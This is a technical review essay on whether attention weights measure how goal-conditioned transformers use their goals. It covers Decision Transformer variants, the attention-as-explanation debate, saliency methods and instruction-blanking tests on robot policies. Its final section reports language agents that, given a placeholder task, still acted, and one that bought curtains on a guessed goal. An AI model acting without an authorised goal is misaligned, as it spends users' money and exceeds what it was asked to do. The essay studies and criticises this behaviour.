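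On the same kind of data, the Decision Transformer's errors for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two running robots, were only 7.2 and 8.1, so those agents clearly used their targets. In a sweep in the original paper, Chen and colleagues likewise found that requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated and nearly matched on these two robots. Only two of the twelve errors, those for the ant and HalfCheetah on medium data, are above 28.6. An agent that always scored about 81 would have an error of about 37, so the agents in these two cases could have ignored their targets completely.

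The attention plot covers only the ant on medium-replay data. If scarce attention explains the ant's weak response, then the HalfCheetah agent, which followed its target well, should attend to returns more. Tanaka and colleagues could have tested this by computing the goal share for all twelve data sets and comparing it with the sweep errors. The one available comparison is discouraging for their explanation. Kim and colleagues saw dips at the return tokens on Hopper's medium data, but the Decision Transformer's error there was 16.3, well below what an agent that ignored its target could achieve. (The two teams trained separate networks, so this is only a hint.)

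The choice of targets can change the result of a sweep. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested returns at intervals of 100 points, which gave at least 32 targets per data set, and ran 30 episodes for each. They measured error as the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large misses extra weight. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RADT had an error of 50.15, against 30.93 for the Decision Transformer. In Tanaka and colleagues' sweep on the same data, RADT's error was 1.8.

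The most likely reason is the range of target returns. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the returns common in each data set. Yang and Zhang used targets up to 12,135 points, an expert's score, for every HalfCheetah data set, although Decision Transformers trained on the medium-replay data usually reach only about 40 percent of that. Over evenly spaced targets from 0 to 100, an agent that matched every target up to 40 and scored 40 for all higher ones would have a root-mean-square error of about 26.8. An agent that always scored 40 would have an error of about 30.6. Over such a wide range, the error barely distinguishes an agent that uses its goal wherever it can from one that never does.

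A plot of achieved against requested return is more informative than the average error because it separates these two agents. Yang and Zhang published such plots and report that the Decision Transformer showed almost no sensitivity to the requested return on HalfCheetah. These plots still measure achievement rather than goal use. Yang and Zhang came closer to measuring behaviour when they recorded their own agent's running speed, which increased when they requested a higher return.

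### Which part of the new model helped?

Tanaka and colleagues built RADT so that the network could not ignore the returns. They removed the return tokens from the main sequence, so that states and actions attended to one another there, and reintroduced the returns in two ways.

In the first, an extra attention step lets each state or action token $x$ read the return tokens and nothing else. The result $z$ is a weighted average of their value vectors, and the network adds it to $x$ with a learned gain $\lambda$ for each dimension:

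$$x' = x + (1 + \lambda) \otimes z,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies the vectors element by element. In this step the goal share is 100 percent by construction. The paper's comparison of attention plots, in which RADT attends only to returns, therefore displays a design decision and not something that the network learned.

The second way uses no attention weights. A small network turns the return at each step into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, and applies them to the state or action at the same step after normalising it:

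$$s' = (1 + \gamma) \otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s) + \beta.$$

To separate the effects of the two parts, Tanaka and colleagues trained versions of RADT with only one part each. They also trained a version with the attention part but without its learned gain. The table shows the versions' errors on the medium-replay data relative to those of the Decision Transformer.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
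|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Scale and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Attention only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Attention only, no learned gain | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Decision Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the agent ignored its target because too little attention went to the returns, an attention step that reads only returns should have largely solved the problem. Without the learned gain, this step reduced the error by 26 percent on the ant and by 1 percent on Hopper. Adding the gain helped much more on the ant and HalfCheetah. The gain changes how strongly the step's result counts relative to what the state token already holds, while all of the step's attention still goes to returns.

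The version with only the scale and shift gives the returns no attention, yet on the ant it reduced the error by 81 percent, to about 4.4 points. An agent can therefore follow its target closely with a goal share of zero if the target enters by another route. The earlier argument that the target's effect must pass through attention weights applies only when the target has no other route into the model.

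The ranking of the two parts is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure comes from three training runs. On the ant, the attention-only version had an error of about 9.7 points with a standard error of about 3.9, so its gap to the scale-and-shift version could be partly luck. The order is the same for all four robots, though, which makes luck less likely. But on four Atari games, the attention part did as well as the scale and shift or better. Relative to the Decision Transformer, its error was 0.59 on Pong and 0.81 on Seaquest, while the scale and shift had errors of 0.91 and 0.95. On Qbert, both had an error of 0.24. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the attention part's advantage to the long delays between actions and rewards in these games, where reading returns from several past steps may help.

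These experiments show that RADT's new parts work, but they can't show why the original model failed. RADT takes the returns out of competition with the other tokens, adds parameters, and gives the returns a more direct effect on the features. Any of these changes could make up for a weakness that had nothing to do with attention.

### Data, scale and training

Two of RADT's results suggest that the training data matter at least as much as the architecture. Its error was 36.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data, nearly the same as the Decision Transformer's 36.9, and 26.3 on Ant's medium data. Medium data come from a single partly trained agent, so most of the recorded returns are similar. Averaged over the four robots, the Decision Transformer's error was 12.7 on medium-replay, 17.3 on medium-expert and 28.5 on medium. RADT's errors on the same datasets were 3.4, 8.9 and 20.0.

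Tanaka and colleagues blame the two worst results on the very uneven distribution of returns in those data sets. For agents with flat responses, including the Decision Transformer on the ant's medium-replay data, they suggest in the appendix that the models overfit to targets where the data are concentrated. They therefore explain the same agent's failure by scarce attention in the main text and by overfitting in the appendix. Both explanations could be true, but then the scarce attention might be an effect of the data. If the return rarely helps to predict the recorded action, training does little to increase attention to it.

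A more mundane possibility is that the returns were scaled down too much. Before training, programmers usually divide returns by a constant to bring them into the same range as the other inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, warns that the model may ignore the return if this constant is too large, and that the return may dominate the embedding if it is too small. If a user can ask for 1,000 or 4,000 points, dividing by 1,000 gives the network 1 or 4, while dividing by 100,000 gives it 0.01 or 0.04, which makes the two return tokens almost identical. Even a head that placed all its attention on such tokens would detect little difference between the goals.

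Yang and Zhang give the best evidence that the training objective matters. Their method, Q-Align DT, uses a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. During training, they shift all the return tokens in the window by the same random amount $\delta$ and compare the predicted action $\hat a^{\delta}$ with the original prediction $\hat a$. They add a penalty whenever

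$$\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s, \hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat a)\big) < 0,$$

that is, whenever asking for more leads to an action that the critic considers worse, or asking for less leads to one that it considers better.

Adding this penalty to an ordinary Decision Transformer reduced its average error over nine data sets by about 40 percent, from 21.39 to 12.76. The return tokens still competed with states and actions for attention, so this competition alone does not make the agent ignore its target. Yang and Zhang did not report how the attention weights changed. The penalty may have worked by increasing attention to the returns, by changing what information the attention heads pass on, or by changing how later layers use that information.

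They also tried a small change to the architecture, a convolution that mixes the queries, keys and values of up to six neighbouring tokens. The convolution alone reduced the error only to 19.27, while combining it with the penalty reduced the error to 9.12. With the convolution, the value vector at a state token contains part of the return token just before it. Attention to the state token therefore also brings in return information, which a score that counts only attention to return tokens does not measure.

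### Agents with no return tokens to attend to

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, went further and removed the returns from the transformer's input. They argue that nearly all of these tokens are redundant. Because each return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward received, a window of returns contains the same information as the latest return and the rewards already collected:

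$$(\hat R_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat R_t) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (r_{t-K+1}, \dots, r_{t-1},\ \hat R_t).$$

In the standard formulation of decision problems with hidden states, past observations and actions already contain all the relevant information about the current situation. Past rewards then add nothing, and only $\hat R_t$ provides information about what the user wants next. Wang and colleagues note that this fails if rewards contain information that the observations don't, or if someone outside the system changes the goal during an episode in a way that the agent can't infer from its history.

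The transformer in the Decoupled Decision Transformer receives only observations and actions. Just before the action prediction, a single linear layer turns the latest target return into a scale and a shift for the transformer's final output vector. This layer's weights start at zero, so the target has no effect at the start of training. If the trained agent uses its goal, it must do so through what this layer learned. The attention weights show no sign of that use because the transformer never receives the target.

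On nine robot data sets, the Decoupled Decision Transformer averaged 82.6, compared with 75.0 for the ordinary version. Nearly half of the gain came from Hopper's medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Both models scored 0.93 in 2048, a puzzle game with sparse rewards and a lot of chance.

Wang and colleagues also kept the original architecture but masked every return token except the latest. In a full 30-step window, this blocks 29 of the 30 return tokens. If attention were spread evenly over the remaining tokens, the share going to return tokens would fall from 34 percent to less than 2 percent. The average score was practically unchanged at 75.3, even though far fewer return tokens were visible and their actual share of attention was probably much smaller.

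None of these results measures goal use directly, because Wang and colleagues reported scores without varying the target. The evidence that a scale and shift can make an agent follow different targets comes from RADT, which applies them throughout the network rather than only at the end.

To explain the improvement, Wang and colleagues again plotted attention weights, averaged over the first 1,000 steps on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The ordinary Decision Transformer's attention was scattered, while the new model's was concentrated on recent steps, where the relevant information should be. They inferred that removing the returns lets the network allocate attention more efficiently. But the masked version also hid nearly all the returns, and it brought almost no gain. If redundant returns did harm mainly by distracting attention, masking them should have helped more.

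*Less is More* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes scattered attention in the Decision Transformer to mixing states, actions and returns in one sequence. Its model merges the three tokens of each step into one and averages over the steps instead of using attention. The model scored 9.3 percent higher than the Decision Transformer on the same family of robot benchmarks. Because every merged token includes the return, there are no separate goal tokens whose share of attention could be computed.

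### Commands that may get plenty of attention

An upside-down reinforcement learning agent provides an opposite case. In the University of Groningen bachelor's thesis *Low-Latency Language-Action Foundation Models via Upside-Down RL*, Sawala (2025) trained several agents to control the ant from a desired return and a desired horizon. One of them, UDRLt, is a small transformer with three input tokens: the current state and the two commands. Its input contains no earlier steps, so it can't continue a pattern of movement from them.

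Sawala tested the agents with desired returns from zero to above the training data's maximum of just under 4,800. Each target was run ten times, with the horizon fixed at 1,000 steps. A Decision Transformer did not respond to the target. UDRLt earned more reward but followed its commands inconsistently. A plain feed-forward network without attention followed them closely within the range of the training data, so that data contained enough information to learn from. UDRLt-MLP, in which the transformer processes only the state and a separate network combines its output with the commands, also followed them well.

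Sawala then averaged UDRLt's attention scores over about 100,000 samples and took them as a sign that the model recognised both commands as highly necessary. On this reading, the model attended to its commands but failed to turn them into the right actions. Sawala suggests that the information was lost while the transformer processed the state. UDRLt would then be the reverse of Tanaka and colleagues' ant, with ample attention but poor control.

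However, two of the three tokens are commands, so even attention would give them 67 percent. The thesis also doesn't specify which tokens the attention came from. In this transformer all three can attend to one another, so the average may include attention from the commands to themselves.

UDRLt-MLP also differs from UDRLt in more than one way. Sawala writes that the only difference is whether the transformer receives the commands, but the thesis's list of settings shows that UDRLt turns its features into an action with a linear projection, while UDRLt-MLP uses a six-layer network. The extra layers may allow UDRLt-MLP to combine the commands with the state. However, Sawala tried much larger transformers and action heads for UDRLt, and more complex encoders for the commands, and none improved its control. The size of the action head is therefore a less likely explanation than where the commands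 enter the network.

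## Is an attention weight a measure of influence?

Tanaka and colleagues took low attention to the return tokens as a sign that the target had little influence on the action. Sawala took the attention scores of the commands as a sign that the network needed the commands. Both inferences assume that an attention weight measures influence. Researchers in natural language processing have debated this assumption since 2019, first in studies of small text classifiers and later in studies of transformers.

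### The 2019 experiments

In the simple classifiers of the original dispute, an encoder turned each word of a text into a vector, one attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first point, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is removed). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every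 pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

For IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both were around 0.1. On nearly all the data sets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that handles each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations. An LSTM can mix information from the whole text into every word's vector, so attention to the vector at "waste" is not just attention to the word "waste".

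To check the second point, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the classifier's attention fell mainly on "waste". They found a weighting that moved it to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They found very different alternatives for many texts. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where a few telling words determine the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

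Changing the attention weights hardly changes the output when the vectors being weighted are similar. Suppose the vectors at two words would contribute 2.0 and 2.1 to the output score if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 2.01, and swapping the weights gives 2.09.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In networks that attended to sentences, they compared erasing the sentence with the highest weight to erasing a random one. In 8 to 12 percent of documents, the decision changed only when they erased the highest-weighted sentence, and in 1 to 3 percent, only when they erased the random one. In most documents, neither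 erasure changed the decision. They point out that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic, so the classifier can do without any one of them.

They then erased items in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In networks without an encoder, where each vector still represented a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

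### Which alternatives count?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains an output depends on what one means by an explanation. A plausible explanation gives people a convincing reason for the output, while a faithful one reflects how the model arrived at it. An explanation can still be plausible when a second one exists. For goal use, though, only faithfulness matters, because the question is what the agent does with its goal.

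Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with uniform ones and retrains the network. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) from 0.775 to 0.706. On the hockey and baseball posts, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded that task and another news task from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had also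 found their weakest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts.

The second test trains eight networks from different random initial weights and measures how much their attention varies. The attention patterns were similar on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They differed a lot on the negative diabetes cases, so very different attention weights are less remarkable there.

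The third test gives fixed attention weights from another source to a simple network that handles each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help the network. The fourth test trains a whole network as an adversary, to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different from the original's as possible. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

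| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDb. On diabetes they were better than uniform weights but far behind the LSTM's, and they matched the LSTM's only on anemia. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. That is different from how much those words influenced the LSTM, because a set of weights could help another network greatly even if it had little effect in its own.

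The adversary's results support the critics more than the paper's title suggests. On IMDb, its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap), while a network trained only to match the original's predictions differed by 0.043. Yet the adversary's F1 score was 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention can vary much less freely than the text-by-text search had suggested, but they confirmed that, for some tasks, a model can be trained to perform about as well with different attention. Two agents might likewise respond equally well to their goals with very different goal shares, so a difference in goal share is weak evidence of a difference in goal use.

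### Saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input tokens mattered for a prediction, when input saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Most of these methods follow the whole computation from input to output. An attention weight describes only one step in the middle, where each token's vector may already contain information from other tokens. Researchers were already checking attention against gradients, so they could have used the gradients directly, which usually takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

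The simplest method takes the gradient of an output score $f$ with respect to a token's input vector $x_i$. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that vector. The dot product of the gradient and the vector, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, estimates how much the token contributed to this particular output. Occlusion methods erase the token and measure the change in output directly. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs.

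Plain gradients can miss an influence that has levelled off. Suppose a simulated robot runs at full speed for any target return above 60 and slows down only for lower targets. At a target of 100, a slight change makes no difference, so the gradient at the return tokens is zero. Yet a target of 20 would slow the robot down. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. If the baseline is the same situation $h$ with another goal $g'$, and $G$ is the set of goal tokens, then

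$$\sum_{i \in G} \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(h,\, g' + t(g - g')\big) \cdot (g_i - g'_i)\, dt \;=\; f(h, g) - f(h, g').$$

The right-hand side is the change in the action's score when the goal changes, which you can measure by running the agent twice. The integral also divides that change among the goal tokens. When the goal is a return, the points along the path are real intermediate targets, but the point halfway between the vectors for "red" and "blue" may not correspond to any word.

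Recent work evaluates saliency scores by the same standard. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a score faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while the changes people make are large. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) is more favourable to gradients. It shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and found that the effects correlated strongly with gradient-based scores, most closely when the underlying relationships were linear. Gradients are therefore a reasonable guide to goal use if the action responds fairly evenly over the range of goals in question, which is not true of the robot that runs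 at full speed above 60.

Erasing tokens has its own weakness, which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. An input with a token erased may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the token mattered.

### From one attention layer to many heads

An agent's goal is usually less redundant than the film reviews given to these classifiers, where a dozen words may express the same opinion. If a table holds a red cup and a blue cup, only the instruction specifies which one to pick up. The Decision Transformer is an exception. Its 30 return tokens nearly duplicate one another, and masking 29 of them left its average score practically unchanged. Erasing the return token with the highest weight could therefore have almost no effect, even if the agent depends heavily on its target.

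The mixing of tokens matters more in agents than in the classifiers. In the first layer of a transformer, each token still represents only itself, as in Serrano and Smith's networks without an encoder, but later layers can amplify, change or discard what the first layer collects. The last layer is closer to the action, but by then the vector at an instruction token may contain information from the image, and vice versa. Most agents have no layer like the single attention layer in the 2019 classifiers without an encoder, which read unmixed words and sat just before the output.

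With many heads, researchers also have to decide how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let experiments decide. They removed random sets of tokens from a language model's input and measured how the probability of its original answer changed. They then fitted one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$, so that the score

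$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

would predict those changes, where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the head's attention to part $i$ of the input. The average goal share from earlier is the special case in which every head has the same coefficient.

Equal coefficients worked poorly for some models. In one example with Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The fitted coefficients predicted the effects of removing tokens better than both the plain average and a gradient score in all three models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested. They performed about as well as methods that remove tokens dozens of times for every new answer. Attention weights thus contained a good deal of information about influence, but extracting it required fitting the coefficients to measured effects of removal. Fitting took 2,000 examples with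 32 removals each, after which scoring a new answer took less than half the compute of a forward pass.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. Each image region gets one attention value per head, or 1,152 values in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these values to predict what would happen without that region. The training examples include only those where the model's final answer was correct. An estimator trained only on an agent's successes might be least reliable on the agent's failures, where people most want to know whether the agent ignored the goal.

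Another way to test whether attention matters is to increase it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in small language models, because earlier experiments had suggested that these tokens help to carry context. Attention to them rose by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, seemed to get worse in a larger Llama model, and changed in both directions in a fourth model. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than through how much attention they receive. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they verified the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They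 also applied the bonus to every head at once, which could cancel out a benefit in a few of them.

### A planner whose attention matches its mechanism

Researchers know what attention to the goal should do in one kind of goal-directed transformer. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through a network of nodes. Each training sequence lists the start node, the target node, and then a valid path between them. The second token is the goal, and each next node the model predicts is an action.

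To choose well, the model needs a node that is connected to the current node and from which the target can be reached. For a simplified transformer with one layer and one head, which places all its attention on the target, Wang and colleagues showed that the probability of moving to node $k$ is

$$p(k) \propto \exp\big(W^M_{\text{current},\,k} + W^V_{\text{target},\,k}\big).$$

They proved that training pushes the first matrix, in the feed-forward part, towards a table of the connections in the training paths. It pushes the second, which produces the value vectors, towards a table of which nodes have led to which targets. If node 5 connects to nodes 7 and 8, and only node 7 leads to target 9, both terms are high only for node 7. If the target changes to one that only node 8 leads to, the model moves to node 8.

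They then trained ordinary one-layer, one-head transformers without fixing the attention. Almost all of the attention went to the target, especially in the more accurate models, and the models' weights contained both tables. A follow-up, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), tracked attention during different kinds of training. In supervised training, attention to the target peaked early and then declined slowly, but remained dominant. The team suggests that the model was overfitting and developing auxiliary strategies. With Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, attention to the target rose above 95 percent. At the third move of a path, the model can attend to five tokens, so evenly spread attention would give the target only 20 percent.

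Attention is a good sign of goal use here because the model is small. The goal is a single token, and with only one layer, no other token can carry information about it. The model's one head feeds directly into the prediction. Researchers could also inspect the value weights and confirm that they hold the information the task requires. In a two-layer version, both layers also attended mainly to the target and the current node, but this is weaker evidence because the current node's vector can include information from earlier tokens by the second layer.

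Even in the one-layer planner, attention weights do not rank the inputs by influence. The current node matters as much as the target, since a move to an unconnected node is always wrong. But the current node's information reaches the output through the residual connection, which needs no attention. Similarly, the latest state token in a Decision Transformer keeps the information it already has without any attention weight. Comparing the attention to states with the attention to returns therefore understates how much the current state can influence the action.

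Heavy attention to the target doesn't guarantee a valid path either. The planners learned only the routes that appeared in training, and they did much worse when a path from A to C required joining a training path from A to B with another from B to C. They still used the target in such cases, but their value weights had no entry for the right next step.

### Attention that moves with the task

Much larger models also provide a favourable case. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave models with up to seven billion parameters a picture of a fruit, an unrelated arithmetic puzzle and an instruction to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. For each word of the answer, they summed the attention to each of four groups (the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier words of the answer) and averaged each sum over all layers and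 heads. They then subtracted each group's mean over all steps and examples, leaving only the rises and falls around it.

The model attended most to the image when it named the fruit and most to the puzzle when it gave the number. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again when the model moved from the first task to the second. When Gupta and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the image and puzzle peaks also switched order.

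They tested these readings by blocking attention to one group at a chosen moment. In the larger LLaVA-OneVision model, blocking the image while the model named the fruit reduced accuracy from 65 to 15 percent. Blocking it a few words earlier, during "The fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. When they blocked the instruction at the switch between tasks, the model still named the fruit, but the share of responses that answered the puzzle fell from 84 percent to 0.2 percent. Even without blocking, only about 4 percent of those answers were correct, so the answer rate is a more informative measure than accuracy. In this setting, attention to the goal tokens did rise at a moment when the model's output depended on them.

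The raw level of attention would have been misleading. The first token of the input, a formatting marker, received about 30 percent of all attention, yet blocking it reduced neither accuracy nor the answer rate. Its share hardly changed from step to step, so subtracting the mean removed it. The method also avoids several problems with goal shares. It compares the same group of tokens in the same model at different moments, so group size and position stay constant, and a short answer barely changes the context length. The task helps too, because the image and the puzzle contain no information about each other. The timing of a peak still has to be interpreted carefully, since attention to the image stayed high for one more step after "strawberry" because the model was then processing that word as its latest input.

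On a harder task, Gupta and colleagues used attention patterns to help diagnose a failure. The models had to describe a spatial relation in an image and a conflicting one in a caption. The larger LLaVA-OneVision model got both right in 21 percent of cases, and it attended mostly to the caption even while describing the image. When the researchers increased attention to the image at the first word of the image's relation, and to the caption at the first word of the caption's relation, the model got both right in 50 percent of cases. Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer lowered the share to 9 percent. The successful boost multiplied attention about elevenfold at two chosen steps, whereas Dangal and Shakya had applied their bonus everywhere and raised attention by at most a quarter.

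## What do removing and replacing the goal show?

Gupta and colleagues checked their attention curves by also blocking attention and seeing whether the answers changed. Researchers have five main ways to interfere with an agent's goal. They can blank it, replace it with a meaningless placeholder, swap in another goal, block attention to the goal tokens, or copy activations from a run with one goal into a run with another. The first three change only the input, so anyone who can run the agent can try them, while the last two require access to the network's internals.

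All five tests can mislead. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, the agent may get the same information from somewhere else, or the scene may already reveal the task.

### Blanking the goal

Running a trained agent with an empty instruction shows whether it needs the instruction to do the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried this on five robot policies in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. In LIBERO-Object, unlike in LIBERO-Goal, each scene has only one task.

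| Policy | LIBERO-Object, correct / empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct / empty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% / 96.0% | 98.0% / 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% / 70.0% | 97.0% / 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% / 60.0% | 94.0% / 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% / 31.6% | 92.6% / 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% / 0.0% | not reported |

Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task open. That fits most of the table, but we can learn little from it about how the policies use an instruction when they have one. OpenVLA-OFT might infer the task from the scene when the instruction is missing and still follow an instruction that conflicts with the scene. High success after blanking shows that the policy doesn't need the instruction, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores the instruction when it is present.

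Failure after the instruction is removed is just as hard to interpret. SmolVLA failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes with an empty prompt, although the scene revealed the task. In a smaller check, it also failed in all 12 trials with a single-token prompt and all 12 with an irrelevant one, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. It may have needed the information in the instruction, or the strange prompts may have disrupted it. Another SmolVLA network, trained for the easy tasks of the MetaWorld benchmark, did almost as well without the instruction (82.0 percent) as with it (85.0 percent), so the effect of removing the instruction depends on training and not only on the architecture.

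### Training without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy on images alone, so that missing instructions could not disrupt it, and compared it with the same design trained on images and instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the image-only policy succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials and the instructed one in 47.8 percent. With 50 trials per task, the gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so it could be partly chance. On LIBERO, the image-only policy failed only on the Goal tasks. It scored 99.6 percent on the Object tasks (98.8 with instructions), 90.2 on Spatial (97.8) and 86.0 on Long (92.0).

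These results measure how much the scenes give away. They show that a policy *could* do nearly as well on RoboCasa without reading anything, but not that the instructed policy does so. Lian and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion, that standard policies often ignore language. The blanking results on LIBERO-Object count against it as a general rule. Images alone are enough for 99.6 percent there, yet π0.5 and SmolVLA, which had trained with instructions, did badly without them. (They are different networks from the one that Lian and colleagues trained, and the empty prompt was unfamiliar to them.)

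Another of the team's experiments also suggests that the instructed policy did not collapse into an image-only one during training. They trained both versions on real robot recordings, where the image-only policy reached an action loss of 0.13 and the instructed one 0.08. They then tested both on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look quite different. The image-only policy almost never succeeded, which Lian and colleagues call the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But the instructed policy, which has the same design, succeeded in 55.2 percent of trials. If it had collapsed, it should have failed too.

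LangForce, their remedy, rewards the policy for actions that reveal which instruction it received. It adds 64 learned tokens that collect information for the action. In one branch of training these tokens come before the instruction, so the causal mask limits them to the image; in the other they come after it and can read both. Lian and colleagues maximise

$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v),$$

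which is large when the action $a$ makes the instruction $\ell$ easier to guess than the scene $v$ alone does. Success rose from 47.8 to 52.6 percent on RoboCasa and from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on SimplerEnv. The new tokens without the two-branch objective reached 57.5 percent on SimplerEnv, so most of that gain came from the objective.

### A placeholder in place of the task

Liu and colleagues gave language agents the task "xxxx", which, unlike an empty field, makes it obvious that something is missing. The prompt allowed the agents to ask a clarifying question instead of acting, so they had a sensible way to respond. The team took 400 moments from the middle of recorded episodes in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). For each moment, they kept the history, current observation and available actions, and collected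 ten responses from each of five models.

GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 percent of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7 percent in ScienceWorld and 94.6 percent in WebShop. The smaller Qwen3-8B acted in more than 91 percent of its responses in each. Liu and colleagues then separated moments when the context suggested a particular next step, such as opening a closed cabinet after carrying an object to it, from moments when the choice was still open. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of its responses when the context suggested a step and 28.9 percent when the choice was open. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2 and 1.8 percent.

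Many of the models noted in their responses that the goal was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those responses it described the task as missing or unclear. A second language model, used as a judge, rated all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt contained no goal, inferred from the grey curtains it had just selected that grey must have been a requirement, and bought them.

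The curtain purchase also shows a weakness in the test. The recorded histories come from episodes with a real task, so the earlier actions contain information about it. Liu and colleagues removed every copy of the task text and left out shopping histories with visible search queries, but they deliberately kept the objects and options the agent had already chosen. An agent that continues from such a history may be guessing the goal rather than acting without one, though a guess is still a poor reason to spend a user's money.

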